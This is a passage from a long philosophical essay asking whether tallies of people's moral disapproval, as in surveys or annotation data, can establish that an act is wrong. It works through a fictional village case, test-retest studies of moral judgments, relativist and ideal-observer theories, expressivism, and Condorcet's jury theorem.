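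But the explanation depends on the size of the party. With 30 guests the average would be (29 − 20)/30 = 0.3, and Tomas's ethical preference would favour the joke. Most people who condemn cruel jokes don't consider how many guests are present. Harsanyi later proposed excluding antisocial preferences such as sadism and malice. If the guests' pleasure is malicious, this gives the right answer for a party of any size, but it requires a further moral judgment about which pleasures count. His contrast is therefore useful for separating approval from liking, but his formula is a theory of what people should approve of, and Tomas can disapprove of the joke without accepting the formula.

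### What a sum of sentiments is

Suppose two groups of four people rate Ana's marriage from 1 ("not at all wrong") to 5 ("very wrong"). The ratings in the first group are 1, 1, 5 and 5, while everyone in the second group gives a 3. Both groups have a mean of 3, but nobody in the first group gave that rating. The standard deviation, a measure of how far ratings spread around their mean, is 2 in the first group and 0 in the second.

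If each answer means "I disapprove this much", each describes a different person's sentiment. Adding the answers together gives a fact about the group, like its combined weight, rather than another sentiment, because the result needn't match what anybody feels. Averaging the answers therefore differs from averaging guesses at the length of a table, where everyone is trying to describe the same thing.

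One remedy is to keep the whole distribution of answers. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as *P*(*j* | *q*, *π*), the probability of each judgment *j* when population *π* answers question *q*. In the first group, ratings of 1 and 5 each have a probability of one half, while in the second, a rating of 3 has a probability of 1. They treat predicting this distribution as a different task from deriving a verdict from moral principles, and someone could be good at either task and bad at the other.

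Keeping the distribution doesn't help if people use the scale differently. Let *s* be the strength of someone's disapproval, and suppose she turns it into a rating by the rule

*r* = *a* + *bs*,

where *a* is the number she gives when she doesn't disapprove at all and *b* is how sharply her ratings rise with her disapproval. Marta and Josef might both feel disapproval of strength 2. If *a* is 1 for both of them, but *b* is 1 for Marta and 2 for Josef, she gives a 3 and he gives a 5. The researcher sees only the ratings, and would conclude that Josef disapproves more.

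She could subtract each person's average rating from each of their answers. This removes *a*, leaving *b*(*s* − *s̄*), where *s̄* is the person's average disapproval. But it also removes the real difference between strict and lenient people. A man who disapproves strongly of everything on the list would look the same as a man who disapproves of nothing.

The mean also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though respondents may only have meant to rank the acts. If a researcher scored the top answer as 7 instead of 5, the answers would keep the same order, but the first group's mean would rise to 4 while the second's stayed at 3. Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem, but they don't show how strongly anyone feels, and people may still differ in how much disapproval they need before they say yes.

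### Asking the same person again

All these calculations assume that each person has a fairly settled sentiment. Researchers can check this with a test-retest study, in which they ask the same people the same question on different occasions.

In a study published in 2023, Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. The participants rated each sacrifice on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. They rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the earlier answers harder to remember.

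About half of the ratings (49%) changed. Many changed only in degree, but an average of 14% of participants crossed the midpoint, ranging from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. Those who crossed moved by an average of 3.56 points, so these were not just small shifts around the midpoint. The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66.

People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and such changes would be no cause for concern. To test whether this explained the reversals, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round. The changes generally didn't last, and people who had switched sides once were more likely to switch again. Only 16% said that thinking about a dilemma or discussing it had changed their mind, and they accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. These self-reports are weak evidence alone, because people don't always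 know why they changed an answer, but they are consistent with the finding that most changes didn't last.

In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that opinions about dilemmas that involve sacrificing strangers were about as stable, on three measures, as responses to items from two general moral questionnaires, even though one might expect such odd dilemmas to produce less stable opinions.

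Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked about something closer to a real decision. Participants saw pairs of fictional patients and chose who should receive the only available kidney. They did this in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs appeared in every session. The larger of two studies analyzed 52 people. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. For the three controversial pairs, they did so 86%, 86% and 88% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 never changed their answer on any repeated pair.

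Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers, since for the controversial pairs they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. People were less consistent when, by their own weights, the two patients scored nearly the same. Some of them may have been indifferent between the patients, and could then have switched their choice without any change in attitude.

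Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants departed from their usual choice about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and were again less consistent on the hard pairs. More than 1,200 people had passed the attention checks, so the results come from the minority who kept returning, who may not be typical.

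Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Some participants seemed to rely on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been working out what mattered to them or getting tired. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, and only the first would be a reason to trust the later answers more.

Unstable moral answers can still convey sentiments. If Josef disapproves of an act on Monday but not on Friday, he can report or express his attitude accurately both times. The change does count against treating his Monday answer as a record of a settled attitude.

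How much this instability matters depends on how it is spread across people. If someone says "wrong" with probability *p* each time, independently, two of her answers will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Suppose 14% of people switch between two rounds. This would happen if everyone had a settled view and gave the opposite answer about 8% of the time, since 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 is roughly 0.15. It would also happen if 72% of people never wavered and the other 28% answered as if tossing a coin. A single answer is good evidence of anyone's attitude in the first case, but in the second, more than a quarter of the answers reflect no settled attitude for or against.

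Two rounds can't show which case is closer to the truth, but ten sessions can help. Boerstler and colleagues found that, for one controversial pair of kidney patients, 20 people always chose the same patient, nine made their usual choice less than 70% of the time, and the rest fell in between. So a single answer to a hard question doesn't show whether the person has a firm view or could easily have answered the other way.

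Inconsistent answers affect totals less than they affect individual responses. If each of the 100 villagers gave the opposite of their usual answer 8% of the time, the expected number who say they disapprove would be 30 × 0.92 + 70 × 0.08, or about 33 instead of 30, and the majority would stay the same. A close result, however, can reverse. In another of the controversial pairs, participants chose Patient A 52.9% of the time. If all 52 had answered only once, A would have received 27 or 28 votes on average, and ordinary wavering could have moved that total by two or three, sometimes enough to give B a majority.

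Researchers who collect people's judgments as data rarely check whether the same person would give the same answer again. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count that found only 56 papers that reported asking the same annotators again, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics research. One researcher interviewed for the paper hadn't heard of the practice. Another thought it was especially important for subjective tasks, because annotators' understanding of what they are judging changes as they work.

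## Judgments as claims about what is correct

Perfectly stable answers still wouldn't show whether Ana did anything wrong. Suppose the persuasive preacher has visited, 95 of the 100 villagers now disapprove of marrying without parental consent, and they say so every time anyone asks. A newspaper prints the figure and draws a conclusion:

1. Most people in the village judge that marrying without consent is wrong.
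2. So marrying without consent is wrong.

Line 1 is about what people think, and line 2 is about how they should behave. Hume complained about steps like this in the *Treatise*. He wrote that in every moral system he had met, the author began by reasoning in the ordinary way about God or human affairs, then suddenly switched from "is" to "ought". Hume wanted to know "how this new relation can be a deduction from others" that are so different from it.

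The newspaper could try to give him the reason he was asking for by adding the premise that whatever most people in the village judge wrong is wrong. The argument would then be valid, but the premise is itself a claim about what is wrong, so the census can't establish it.

The newspaper might reply that the premise is true by definition, because "wrong" just means that most people here disapprove. G. E. Moore argued against definitions of this kind in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He said that whatever definition of "good" anyone offers, we can still sensibly ask whether the thing it describes is good. His example was the proposal that good things are those we desire to desire. If "good" meant that, then asking whether it is good to desire to desire something would mean asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it, which is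 more complicated than anything people have in mind when they ask the question.

Moore wrote about "good", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that the argument works equally well for "right" and "duty". It also works for "wrong". A villager who knows that most of her neighbours disapprove of something can still ask whether it is wrong, which is a separate question. She could also be certain that it is wrong without knowing what most people think.

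Some philosophers consider Moore's argument a fallacy, because two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. So the open question shows, at most, that "wrong" doesn't *mean* "disapproved of here". Wrongness might still consist in local disapproval, but that would be a substantial claim that needs defending.

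### Three ways to fill the gap

At least three bridge principles could connect the villagers' judgments to a conclusion about marrying without consent.

- The making principle: the group's disapproval makes the act wrong.
- The sign principle: the group's disapproval is a reliable sign that the act is wrong.
- The authority principle: the group is entitled to settle how its members will treat the act.

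Under the sign principle, the villagers are something like a panel of witnesses, and whether the principle holds depends on how well they judge such things. Only the making principle would let their opinions settle the matter however well or badly they judge.

The authority principle could justify a decision, perhaps including a company's decision to follow its annotators, without showing that the act being judged is wrong. Suppose a village assembly votes 60 to 40 that couples who marry without consent may not use the village hall. The 40 can accept that the vote settles who gets the hall and still think the majority made a moral mistake, as voters who lose elections routinely do. It may even be wrong for a couple to break into the hall, because people should respect fair votes, though the marriage itself was innocent.

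### How disapproval could make something wrong

Everyone agrees that custom can affect what a person ought to do. The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, gives the example of Jack, who ought to drive on the left in England, and Mary, who ought to drive on the right in France. Jack and Mary may be subject to the same principle, to drive on the side that law and custom designate, so this isn't relativism. Relativists make the stronger claim that people can be subject to different moral demands with no shared moral principle to explain the difference.

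Grammar is a good model for this. In *Relativism*, Shelly Kagan explains on the relativist's behalf that the rules of Spanish grammar hold in Mexico because Mexican speakers largely agree on them. They don't need to be unanimous. An individual can make grammatical mistakes, but it is hard to see how the whole population could be wrong about its own basic rules. If morality works the same way, there are real facts about what Ana should do, and the villagers' agreement is enough to explain where those facts come from.

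The usual reason for thinking that morality does work this way is disagreement. In LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, the philosopher J. David Velleman argues from the observations that people have lived by incompatible moral norms and that nobody has ever shown one set to be universally valid. Velleman grants that this doesn't prove that no universal morality exists, but it is a reason to ask whether moralities could be valid locally. On this view "wrong" is like "tall", which is uninformative without a comparison group. Harman, in *Relativism Truth and Testing*, compares wrongness with motion, since a thing moves only relative to some background.

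Kagan is not persuaded by the argument from moral disagreement. Some societies have believed that the earth is flat, but nobody concludes that it was flat for them. He also doubts that societies differ as deeply as relativists suppose. Two societies may disagree about the death penalty only because one thinks it deters crime.

Relativists answer that moral disputes are different from astronomical ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, last revised June 2026), they contend that two societies can reason well from the same facts and still disagree because their moral frameworks differ. Their opponents expect to find factual error, prejudice or self-interest on at least one side. Neither relativists nor their opponents can prove their case in general, and finding out how much disagreement would remain after the factual errors were corrected would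 take a great deal of work.

Harman has a more ambitious argument, which doesn't rest on disagreement alone. He starts from the premise that moral demands give people compelling reasons to act. A law can apply to someone who has no reason to obey it, but it would be odd to say that a person morally ought to do something she has no reason to do. Harman thinks a person has a compelling reason to do something only if she could reason her way to doing it if she knew the facts and thought clearly. So a moral demand applies to someone only if she accepts it, or would accept it if not for ignorance, a failure to think something through, or a defect such as irrationality. Harman adds that well-informed, rational people can reject each other's moral demands. He thinks some professional criminals, for example, reject the demand not to kill without making any mistake of fact or logic. It follows that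 different people can be subject to different moral demands.

Many philosophers reject the link between moral demands and a person's own reasoning. They would say that the professional killer ought not to kill, whether or not he could reason himself out of it. But even if Harman is right, his argument doesn't support the newspaper. On his view, the demand to ask for consent applies to Ana only if she accepts it, or would accept it if she knew the facts and thought clearly. Ninety-five disapproving neighbours can't impose it on her. He even considers it a misuse of language to judge someone by a morality that she doesn't accept. He also finds it implausible that an act is wrong if some group thinks it is wrong.

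David Wong is another leading relativist whose view gives the newspaper little help. Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, defines the relativist doctrine about moral truth as the claim that no single morality is true or most justified. His own version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most sophisticated so far, starts from the idea that morality's function is to help people cooperate and live well. Because all humans are somewhat self-interested and need one another, any morality that serves this function must include, for example, some rule about returning good for good. Many moralities meet such requirements. Two of them might both value individual rights and social utility but rank them differently, and on Wong's view both moralities could be true.

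Wong's theory fits Ana's village fairly well. One village might give parents a say because it puts family ties first, while another leaves the decision to couples because it puts personal choice first, and perhaps neither is mistaken. Someone who disagrees with the consent rule but grants that her neighbours are reasonable to hold it has what Wong calls moral ambivalence, which he thinks relativism explains best. But in his theory, a morality doesn't have authority in a society just because the society accepts it. A village that required parents to beat disobedient brides would fail the theory's tests even if all 100 villagers approved.

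So the simple form of the making principle, which the newspaper needs, makes a stronger claim than either Harman or Wong does. It is still worth testing because people who say "it's wrong in their culture" often seem to have it in mind.

### Reformers, rival groups and mistaken majorities

On the simple view, the majority's attitude decides what is wrong, so the preacher made marrying without consent wrong by persuading most of the villagers that it was. Only 30 people disapproved before he came, so on this view the marriages were permissible then and his first sermon was false. The same sermon, with the same arguments, became true once he had won over the 51st villager.

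Kagan imagines someone who denounces slavery in a society whose code permits it. If the society's code settles what is wrong there, she is mistaken by definition and the slaveholders are right. It seems backwards to count any reformer as mistaken for this reason, especially one who is on the right side.

Kagan offers the relativist two replies. First, the reformer may be correcting a misunderstanding of her society's moral code rather than attacking it. Speakers can share a mistake about what their grammar permits, and a slave society might likewise have failed to notice that slavery violates values it already holds. Second, the reformer may be attacking the code itself. Her claim is then false at first, but it may become true if she changes enough minds, just as an ungrammatical phrase becomes grammatical when enough people use it.

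The reply about misunderstanding has some historical support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Americans were arguing against slavery before the Civil War, and that progress came partly from people accepting the implications of values they already held. It is less clear that every reform happened this way. The reply about changing minds explains how reformers succeed, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to listen to them. If the slaveholders know that the code permits slavery, relativism implies that they can truthfully tell the reformer she is wrong. The ungrammatical speaker can ignore this kind of correction because little depends on which grammar people adopt, but the slaves' freedom depends on which moral code people adopt.

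The simple view also needs to specify whose disapproval counts. Suppose the original village, where 30 of 100 adults disapprove of marrying without consent, belongs to a valley of 1,000 adults. In the rest of the valley 570 of 900 disapprove, which makes a majority of 600 across the whole valley. On the simple view, Ana's marriage is then permissible if only the village counts and wrong if the whole valley does. Whoever chooses the group therefore settles the moral question, and facts about who disapproves can't determine which group to choose.

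Real people have the same problem. Kagan asks whether someone who is an American, a Hindu and a member of the Mob should follow the largest group, the smallest, or the one he identifies with most. He doesn't think the relativist has an obvious answer, and he sets the problem aside. Relativists also have to decide whether a visitor to Rome is bound by her own society's code or the Romans'.

Relativists can respond to the boundary problem in a couple of ways. Harman allows that a person who accepts two moralities may be subject to both, so she can have acted wrongly relative to one but not the other. He mentions Antigone, who in Greek tragedy buries her brother against the king's orders. This seems to describe her position accurately, but it doesn't help her decide what to do. Another option is to make moral truth relative to individuals instead of groups. That removes the boundary problem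 completely, but it also gives up what many people liked about relativism, that it made morality more than personal opinion.

A relativist's verdict also depends on what makes a code a group's code. In Kagan's description, the usual relativist says that a code belongs to a society because its members accept it, embrace it or strive to conform to it. Kagan doesn't need to choose between these for his purposes, but in Ana's village the choice determines whether she did wrong. Before the preacher came, only 30 villagers accepted the consent rule, while nearly everyone conformed to it, so she did wrong if conformity makes the code but not if acceptance does.

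The relativist can avoid both answers by appealing to deeper values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which what is true for a society depends on what its fundamental standards imply, and its members can be wrong about what they imply. Suppose nearly all the villagers, including most of those the preacher converted, firmly believe that adults may run their own lives as long as they harm nobody. They let each other change jobs, houses and churches without asking permission. If that standard is fundamental, and marrying without consent harms nobody, then the 95 are wrong about Ana by their own standard.

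This theory is much better because it allows that a whole society can be mistaken, and it gives reformers something to appeal to. But a poll about Ana's marriage no longer settles whether the marriage was wrong. The poll measures what people think their values imply, and they may not have thought about it carefully.

The relativist also has to explain why even the deepest standards bind anybody. Harman has suggested that some moral judgments rest on implicit agreements, and agreements do seem to bind people. But if the parents in the village owned all the houses, young couples who needed somewhere to live would be prudent to agree to almost any rule about consent, and it isn't obvious that their agreement would give the rule moral authority. Another suggestion is that a society's standards are those its reasonable and well-informed members would accept. This sounds more promising, but the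 relativist would still have to explain why only members should count, rather than anyone who is reasonable and well informed.

### What people would approve of under better conditions

Some philosophers keep the idea that wrongness depends on somebody's disapproval but drop the assumption that it depends on the disapproval people actually have. Harman reports that Richard Brandt once suggested that "It would be wrong to do X" means roughly that I would feel obligated not to do X if I were "normal, impartial, and fully informed", though Brandt later gave up this suggestion.

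The word "I" here refers to whoever is speaking. If Josef and Marta argue about Ana, he is talking about an improved Josef and she about an improved Marta, so, as under subjectivism, their claims don't contradict each other.

Roderick Firth avoided this in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) by leaving the speaker out. His ideal observer knows every nonmoral fact and can vividly imagine all of it at once. She has no stake, no special attachment to anyone involved, and no inconsistent attitudes, but is otherwise a normal person. On Firth's theory, an act is wrong if any such observer would react to it with a certain kind of disapproval. The theory doesn't require an ideal observer to exist, just as a claim about how a frictionless pendulum would swing doesn't require anyone to have built one.

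Firth chose these traits by looking at how people already assess moral judges. We discount someone's opinion, for example, when she doesn't know the facts or when her brother is involved. This method is meant to keep moral assumptions out of the theory. A difficulty is that ideal observers might not all react alike. If Harman's professional killers have made no mistake, perhaps one of them could learn all the facts, set aside his personal interests and still feel nothing about a murder. Firth would have to say either that such a person isn't normal or that the murder isn't wrong, and the second answer is hard to believe.

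David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) is closer to relativism. He proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By valuing a thing he meant desiring to desire it, so an addict who desires a drug but wishes he didn't does not value it. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. To find out whether a parental say in marriage is valuable, the villagers would have to imagine life with and without it as completely as they could, for parents as well as couples.

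Lewis's "we" means roughly the speaker and people with similar dispositions. If everyone would come to value the same things, values are the same for everyone. If not, they may differ between populations, which Lewis allowed for. His theory is about what is valuable, so it would need an extra step to determine what is wrong.

Moore rejected the proposal that good things are those we desire to desire, and Lewis revived part of it with better conditions. Lewis thought that an analysis could be correct without being obvious, so it can be true even if competent speakers wonder whether it is. That seems a fair reply to Moore, but Lewis still has to show that his own analysis is correct.

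Both theories treat actual opinion as a poor substitute for the opinion that matters. Suppose 50 of the 95 disapproving villagers object only because the preacher told them that couples who marry without consent nearly always separate, but the parish register shows that they separate no more often than anyone else. If the 50 read the register and changed their minds, only 45 villagers would still disapprove, which is no longer a majority. Better information could also increase disapproval. In the original village, perhaps 25 of the 70 who didn't disapprove had never imagined how it feels to learn of a daughter's wedding from the butcher. If imagining it changed their minds, the number who disapprove would rise from 30 to 55.

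A pollster could narrow the gap, but not close it, by telling people the facts before she asks. Nearly everyone in the village is a parent, a child of living parents, or both, so almost nobody is disinterested, and a briefing can't give them the imagination that Firth and Lewis require. Asking people what they would think if they knew everything doesn't help much either, because they can only guess. On these theories the poll is at best evidence of what people would approve of under better conditions, so anyone who relies on it has switched from the making principle to the sign principle.

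### Why realists and expressivists don't count votes

Moral realists have the simplest reason to reject the making principle. They hold that moral facts exist objectively, so the whole village could be wrong about Ana. Kagan suggests taking moral codes at face value. A code's claim that lying is wrong seems to be about lying by anyone, not just by members of one society. If two codes conflict, at most one is correct, and perhaps no society has yet produced a completely correct one.

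Even if moral judgments express attitudes, as expressivists think, counting those attitudes in a poll is different from having one. Harman, stating an objection to a form of relativism, observes that to call a judgment right is to endorse it. So the newspaper endorses the judgment of the 95 if it says they are correct, but not if it only reports how many there are.

Simon Blackburn developed this point in *Spreading the Word*. Suppose someone says that if we all approved of kicking dogs, it would be all right to kick them. Blackburn thought this was a moral judgment, and a nasty one, even though it sounds like a neutral remark about how morality works that an expressivist should accept. The speaker endorses basing our attitudes to kicking dogs on whether other people approve of it, when they should be based on the fact that it hurts the dogs. An expressivist who cares about dogs will condemn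 kicking them even in an imagined world where everyone enjoys it.

On this account, the making principle is a policy of condemning whatever the group condemns. Kagan asks why anybody would adopt it. A person who hates slavery will want to tell people in a slave society to reject their society's code, not to obey it.

Critics doubt that expressivists are entitled to say all this. Some argue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that expressivism is itself committed to a form of relativism. Critics also question whether expressivists can explain what it is to be wrong. Blackburn answers that when I worry that I may be mistaken, I am worrying that I would drop my attitude if I became better informed, more imaginative or otherwise better by standards I endorse. Andy Egan objected in 2007 that this account allows me to think that other people have deeply mistaken attitudes that no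 improvement would remove, but not to suspect that I have any. Even if his objection succeeded, it wouldn't help the newspaper, because a headcount of the villagers wouldn't explain that kind of error either.

### Verdicts on Ana's marriage

The positions differ over what the figures show about Ana. In this table, "open" means that the number of people who disapprove doesn't by itself determine whether she did wrong.

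| Position | What decides whether Ana did wrong | 30 of 100 disapprove | 95 of 100 disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple relativism based on acceptance | Whether most villagers accept the consent rule | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Simple relativism based on conformity | Whether most villagers conform to the rule | Wrong | Wrong |
| Harman's relativism | Whether Ana accepts the demand, or would if informed and rational | Open | Open |
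| Wong's relativism | Whether the village's morality forbids it and does the job of a morality | Open | Open |
| Subjectivism | The attitude of whoever is speaking | "Wrong" is true when the 30 say it | "Wrong" is true when the 95 say it |
| Firth's theory | How any ideal observer would react | Open | Open |
| Lewis's theory, extended to wrongness | What "we" would value after imagining it fully | Open | Open |
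| Realism | The moral facts | Open | Open |
| Expressivism | No count decides it; to answer is to take a moral stand | Open | Open |

The preacher can change the verdict on Ana by changing how many people accept the norm, but only under the version of relativism based on acceptance. The version based on conformity gives the same verdict before and after he preaches, because couples were already asking for consent when he arrived. To apply this version, a pollster would need to observe what people do, since their private opinions wouldn't show whether they conform.

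The figures can still matter where the table entry is "open". A realist may count the humiliation of Ana's parents against the marriage, and 95 disapproving villagers make that humiliation more likely. She might also wonder whether so many people would disapprove if nothing were wrong with the marriage, but in this village she should first consider whether they disapprove because of the preacher.

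## Whether agreement among many people is evidence of correctness

People often treat a large majority as a sign of who is right. If 95 of 100 guests at a hotel say that breakfast ends at ten, a guest who remembers eleven is probably wrong. According to the sign principle, moral disapproval is evidence in the same way, because so many villagers would be unlikely to disapprove of marrying without consent if nothing were wrong with it. The best-known argument for trusting majorities is a theorem that the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

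Suppose a question has two possible answers and one of them is correct. An odd number *n* of judges each vote sincerely for the answer they think correct. Each judge is right with the same probability *p*, and one judge's being right makes no difference to the chance that another is. The probability that the majority is right is then

*M*(*n*, *p*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of *n*.

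With three judges who are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right if exactly two of them are right or if all three are. There are three ways to pick the two, so the probability of a correct majority is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.648. If each judge is right with probability 0.4, that probability is 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352.

| Number of judges | Majority right if *p* = 0.6 | Majority right if *p* = 0.4 |
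|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.021 |

The judges behave like tosses of a slightly biased coin. The bias hardly shows in a few tosses, but over a great many the favored side almost always comes up more often. So as the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if each judge's chance of being right, *p*, is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if *p* is below it.

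A pollster who knows the votes can estimate how likely the majority is to be right. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and every judge has the same probability *p* of being right whichever answer is correct, the odds that the majority is right are (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵈ to 1, where *d* is its lead in votes. Björnsson, in *Experimental philosophy and moral responsibility*, gives the example of 61 judges out of 100 who agree, when each judge is right only 55% of the time. Their lead of 22 votes makes the odds about 83 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%.

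The same calculation gives absurd results for Ana's village. Suppose each villager is right 55% of the time, and count everyone who doesn't disapprove as voting that marrying without consent is permissible. Before the preacher came, the vote was 70 to 30 in favor, giving odds of about 3,000 to 1 that such marriages are permissible. After he left, it was 95 to 5 against, giving odds of about 70 million to 1 that they are wrong. Unless the preacher's success itself made such marriages wrong, at least one of these near-certain conclusions must be mistaken. The mathematics is sound, so at least one of its premises must be false in the village.

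### Whether people do better than chance

The theorem applies even if judges are only slightly better than random. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann, who use it to defend democracy in *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018), say it is hard to see how people could generally be worse than that. Schamberger (2021), in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, replies that if most people share a prejudice, such as racism or sexism, they may well do worse than random on the questions it affects. Asking more of them then makes the majority more likely to be wrong, as the last column of the table shows.

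Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) point out in *Jury Theorems* that being reliably wrong is unstable, because a voter who noticed it could improve by reversing all her judgments. This argument applies well to weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained, but less well to a prejudiced person, who gets no such correction from the world and is likely to hear agreement from people who share the prejudice.

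Schamberger argues from what democracies decide, without trying to measure prejudice. If moral realism is true, moral facts don't change every few years or differ from one country to the next. Parliaments have hundreds of members, so if the members met the premises of Condorcet's jury theorem, nearly all parliaments would reach the same correct decisions. Even two parliaments with only 101 members, each member right 60% of the time, would disagree on only about 4% of questions. But some parliaments have legalised same-sex marriage, euthanasia and certain drugs while others have refused, and new governments often reverse their predecessors' policies.

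A realist could reply that the right law depends on local conditions. Schamberger grants this for some economic policies, since a rich country in a slump may need to spend more while a heavily indebted one shouldn't. But he imagines the members of the British parliament and the US Congress settling permanently in each other's countries and swapping seats. He expects the British politicians to spend more on health care and shorten most prison sentences in the US, and the Americans to do the opposite in Britain. This is a guess, but a plausible one, and it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the politicians rather than from local conditions.

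Another reply is that democracies are young and are slowly converging on the truth, as the spread of same-sex marriage might suggest. Schamberger answers that many Western states also converged on tighter immigration and asylum rules, which most political philosophers presumably don't regard as progress. Anyone who calls one of these trends progress and the other decline is relying on her own moral judgment, so she can't use the trends as evidence for that judgment.

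His argument shows that at least one premise is false of real parliaments, but he acknowledges that it doesn't show which one. If people within each country grow up with the same schools and newspapers, national majorities could differ sharply even if the average voter in every country is somewhat more likely than chance to judge correctly. So the evidence doesn't prove that people are poor moral judges.

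The other half of Schamberger's dilemma arises if we give up realism. Goodin and Spiekermann suggest two alternatives. Under conventionalism, a decision is correct if the community's prevailing values recommend it. Under majoritarianism, it is correct if it is correct from the majority's point of view. Politicians can easily do better than chance at identifying the community's values or the majority's view, because they have opinion polls. But many of them instead vote for what they think is in the national interest, follow their consciences, or vote with their party to avoid trouble. Their votes are therefore poor evidence of the community's values, even if they know those values well. Schamberger adds that both alternatives, like simple relativism, leave reformers little room to criticise a decision.

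Survey respondents can also have mixed aims, even though they have no parties to please. Villagers who read "Is this wrong?" in different ways give answers about different facts. One of Björnsson's conditions for trusting a crowd is that there is one correct answer that doesn't depend on who is answering. Otherwise the errors may cancel out, but combining the correct answers doesn't produce a single correct answer.

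The theorem doesn't require moral realism, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it only requires a fact that makes one answer correct and doesn't depend on how the group reaches its decision. That fact could be something a society constructed earlier or, presumably, how Firth's ideal observer would react. But if an act is wrong simply because most villagers disapprove of it, a majority that honestly reports its disapproval is right by definition, and the theorem isn't needed to show that the majority is reliable.

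### Whether their judgments are independent

Collecting people's answers separately does not guarantee that their judgments are independent, because people who never meet can still make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose 65 villagers changed their minds about marriage because of the same preacher, and each then filled in a pollster's form alone. If they simply trusted him, their 65 answers contain no more information about marriage than his one opinion does.

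Björnsson finds a milder version of this problem in research on moral responsibility. Philosophers have long debated whether people could be responsible for their actions if determinism were true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature settled everything that happens. In two of the best-known studies of people without philosophical training, between 14% and 89% said yes, depending on how the question was worded. In one of these studies, 72% said that a particular man in a deterministic universe could be fully responsible for killing his family, but only 14% said that anybody in such a universe could be fully responsible for their actions, so an investigator could get a majority for either side by choosing the question.

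Many participants also misunderstood the stories. In another study, well over half thought there was some chance that the people in a deterministic story would do something other than what the past and the laws of nature had settled. Of these, 63% agreed that the people were fully responsible, compared with 46% of those who understood that there was no such chance.

Björnsson thinks even confused people could judge responsibility slightly better than chance, because random mistakes cancel out in a large sample. He is more worried that their judgments aren't independent. Participants recruited online rarely influence one another, but they react to the stories in similar ways, and most have similar experiences of blaming people and making excuses. The hundredth participant's answer therefore adds much less evidence than the second's. He thinks the same is true of philosophers, who rely on the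 same few arguments, so a majority of experts wouldn't settle the question either.

People also influence one another directly. In *Virtue Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Hill and Garner use evidence of this to argue that agreement among people who express moral views for the sake of their reputation is weak evidence of correctness. Some of these people say things they don't believe. In one American study of attitudes to immigration, 26% of liberals told interviewers they wanted to restrict it when asked directly, but the estimate from indirect questions was 71%. Others come to believe what the group says. In Solomon Asch's experiments on judging the length of lines, people made mistakes 1% of the time alone and 37% of the time after several actors had given the same wrong answer. A later review found that people conformed about as much when the group wouldn't learn their answers,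 which suggests that many weren't just trying to fit in.

Moral judgments also seem vulnerable to social influence. Hill and Garner describe a 2012 experiment in which people gave their opinion privately, then in a group of actors who disagreed with them, then privately again. In the group, 80% shifted their view, and they did not return to their original view afterwards. People who fill in an anonymous survey at home are under less pressure, but anonymity can only keep them from hiding their opinions, which they may have picked up from friends earlier.

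Dietrich and Spiekermann explain why holding the shared influences fixed doesn't rescue the theorem. Once we take the sermon as given, the villagers' remaining differences may well be independent. But the villagers would then have to be more often right than wrong given that particular sermon, and they won't be if it is misleading. It is much more plausible that they are better than chance on average, across all the questions they ever consider. Across all those questions, though, their errors are linked, because good sermons help everyone and bad ones mislead everyone. The theorem requires independence and competence at once, and neither fixing the sermon nor averaging over all questions makes both plausible.

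Dietrich and Spiekermann propose a weaker premise, that judges face questions on which they do well at least as often as questions on which they do equally badly. Suppose the judges' shared evidence points the right way on 70% of questions, and each judge is right on those with probability 0.8. On the other 30% the evidence is misleading, and each judge is right with probability only 0.2. Each judge's overall probability of being right is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If 101 judges with that probability were fully independent, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. With the shared evidence, the majority is right only about 70% of the time, and adding more judges wouldn't raise that figure, because the majority is nearly always wrong when the evidence is misleading.

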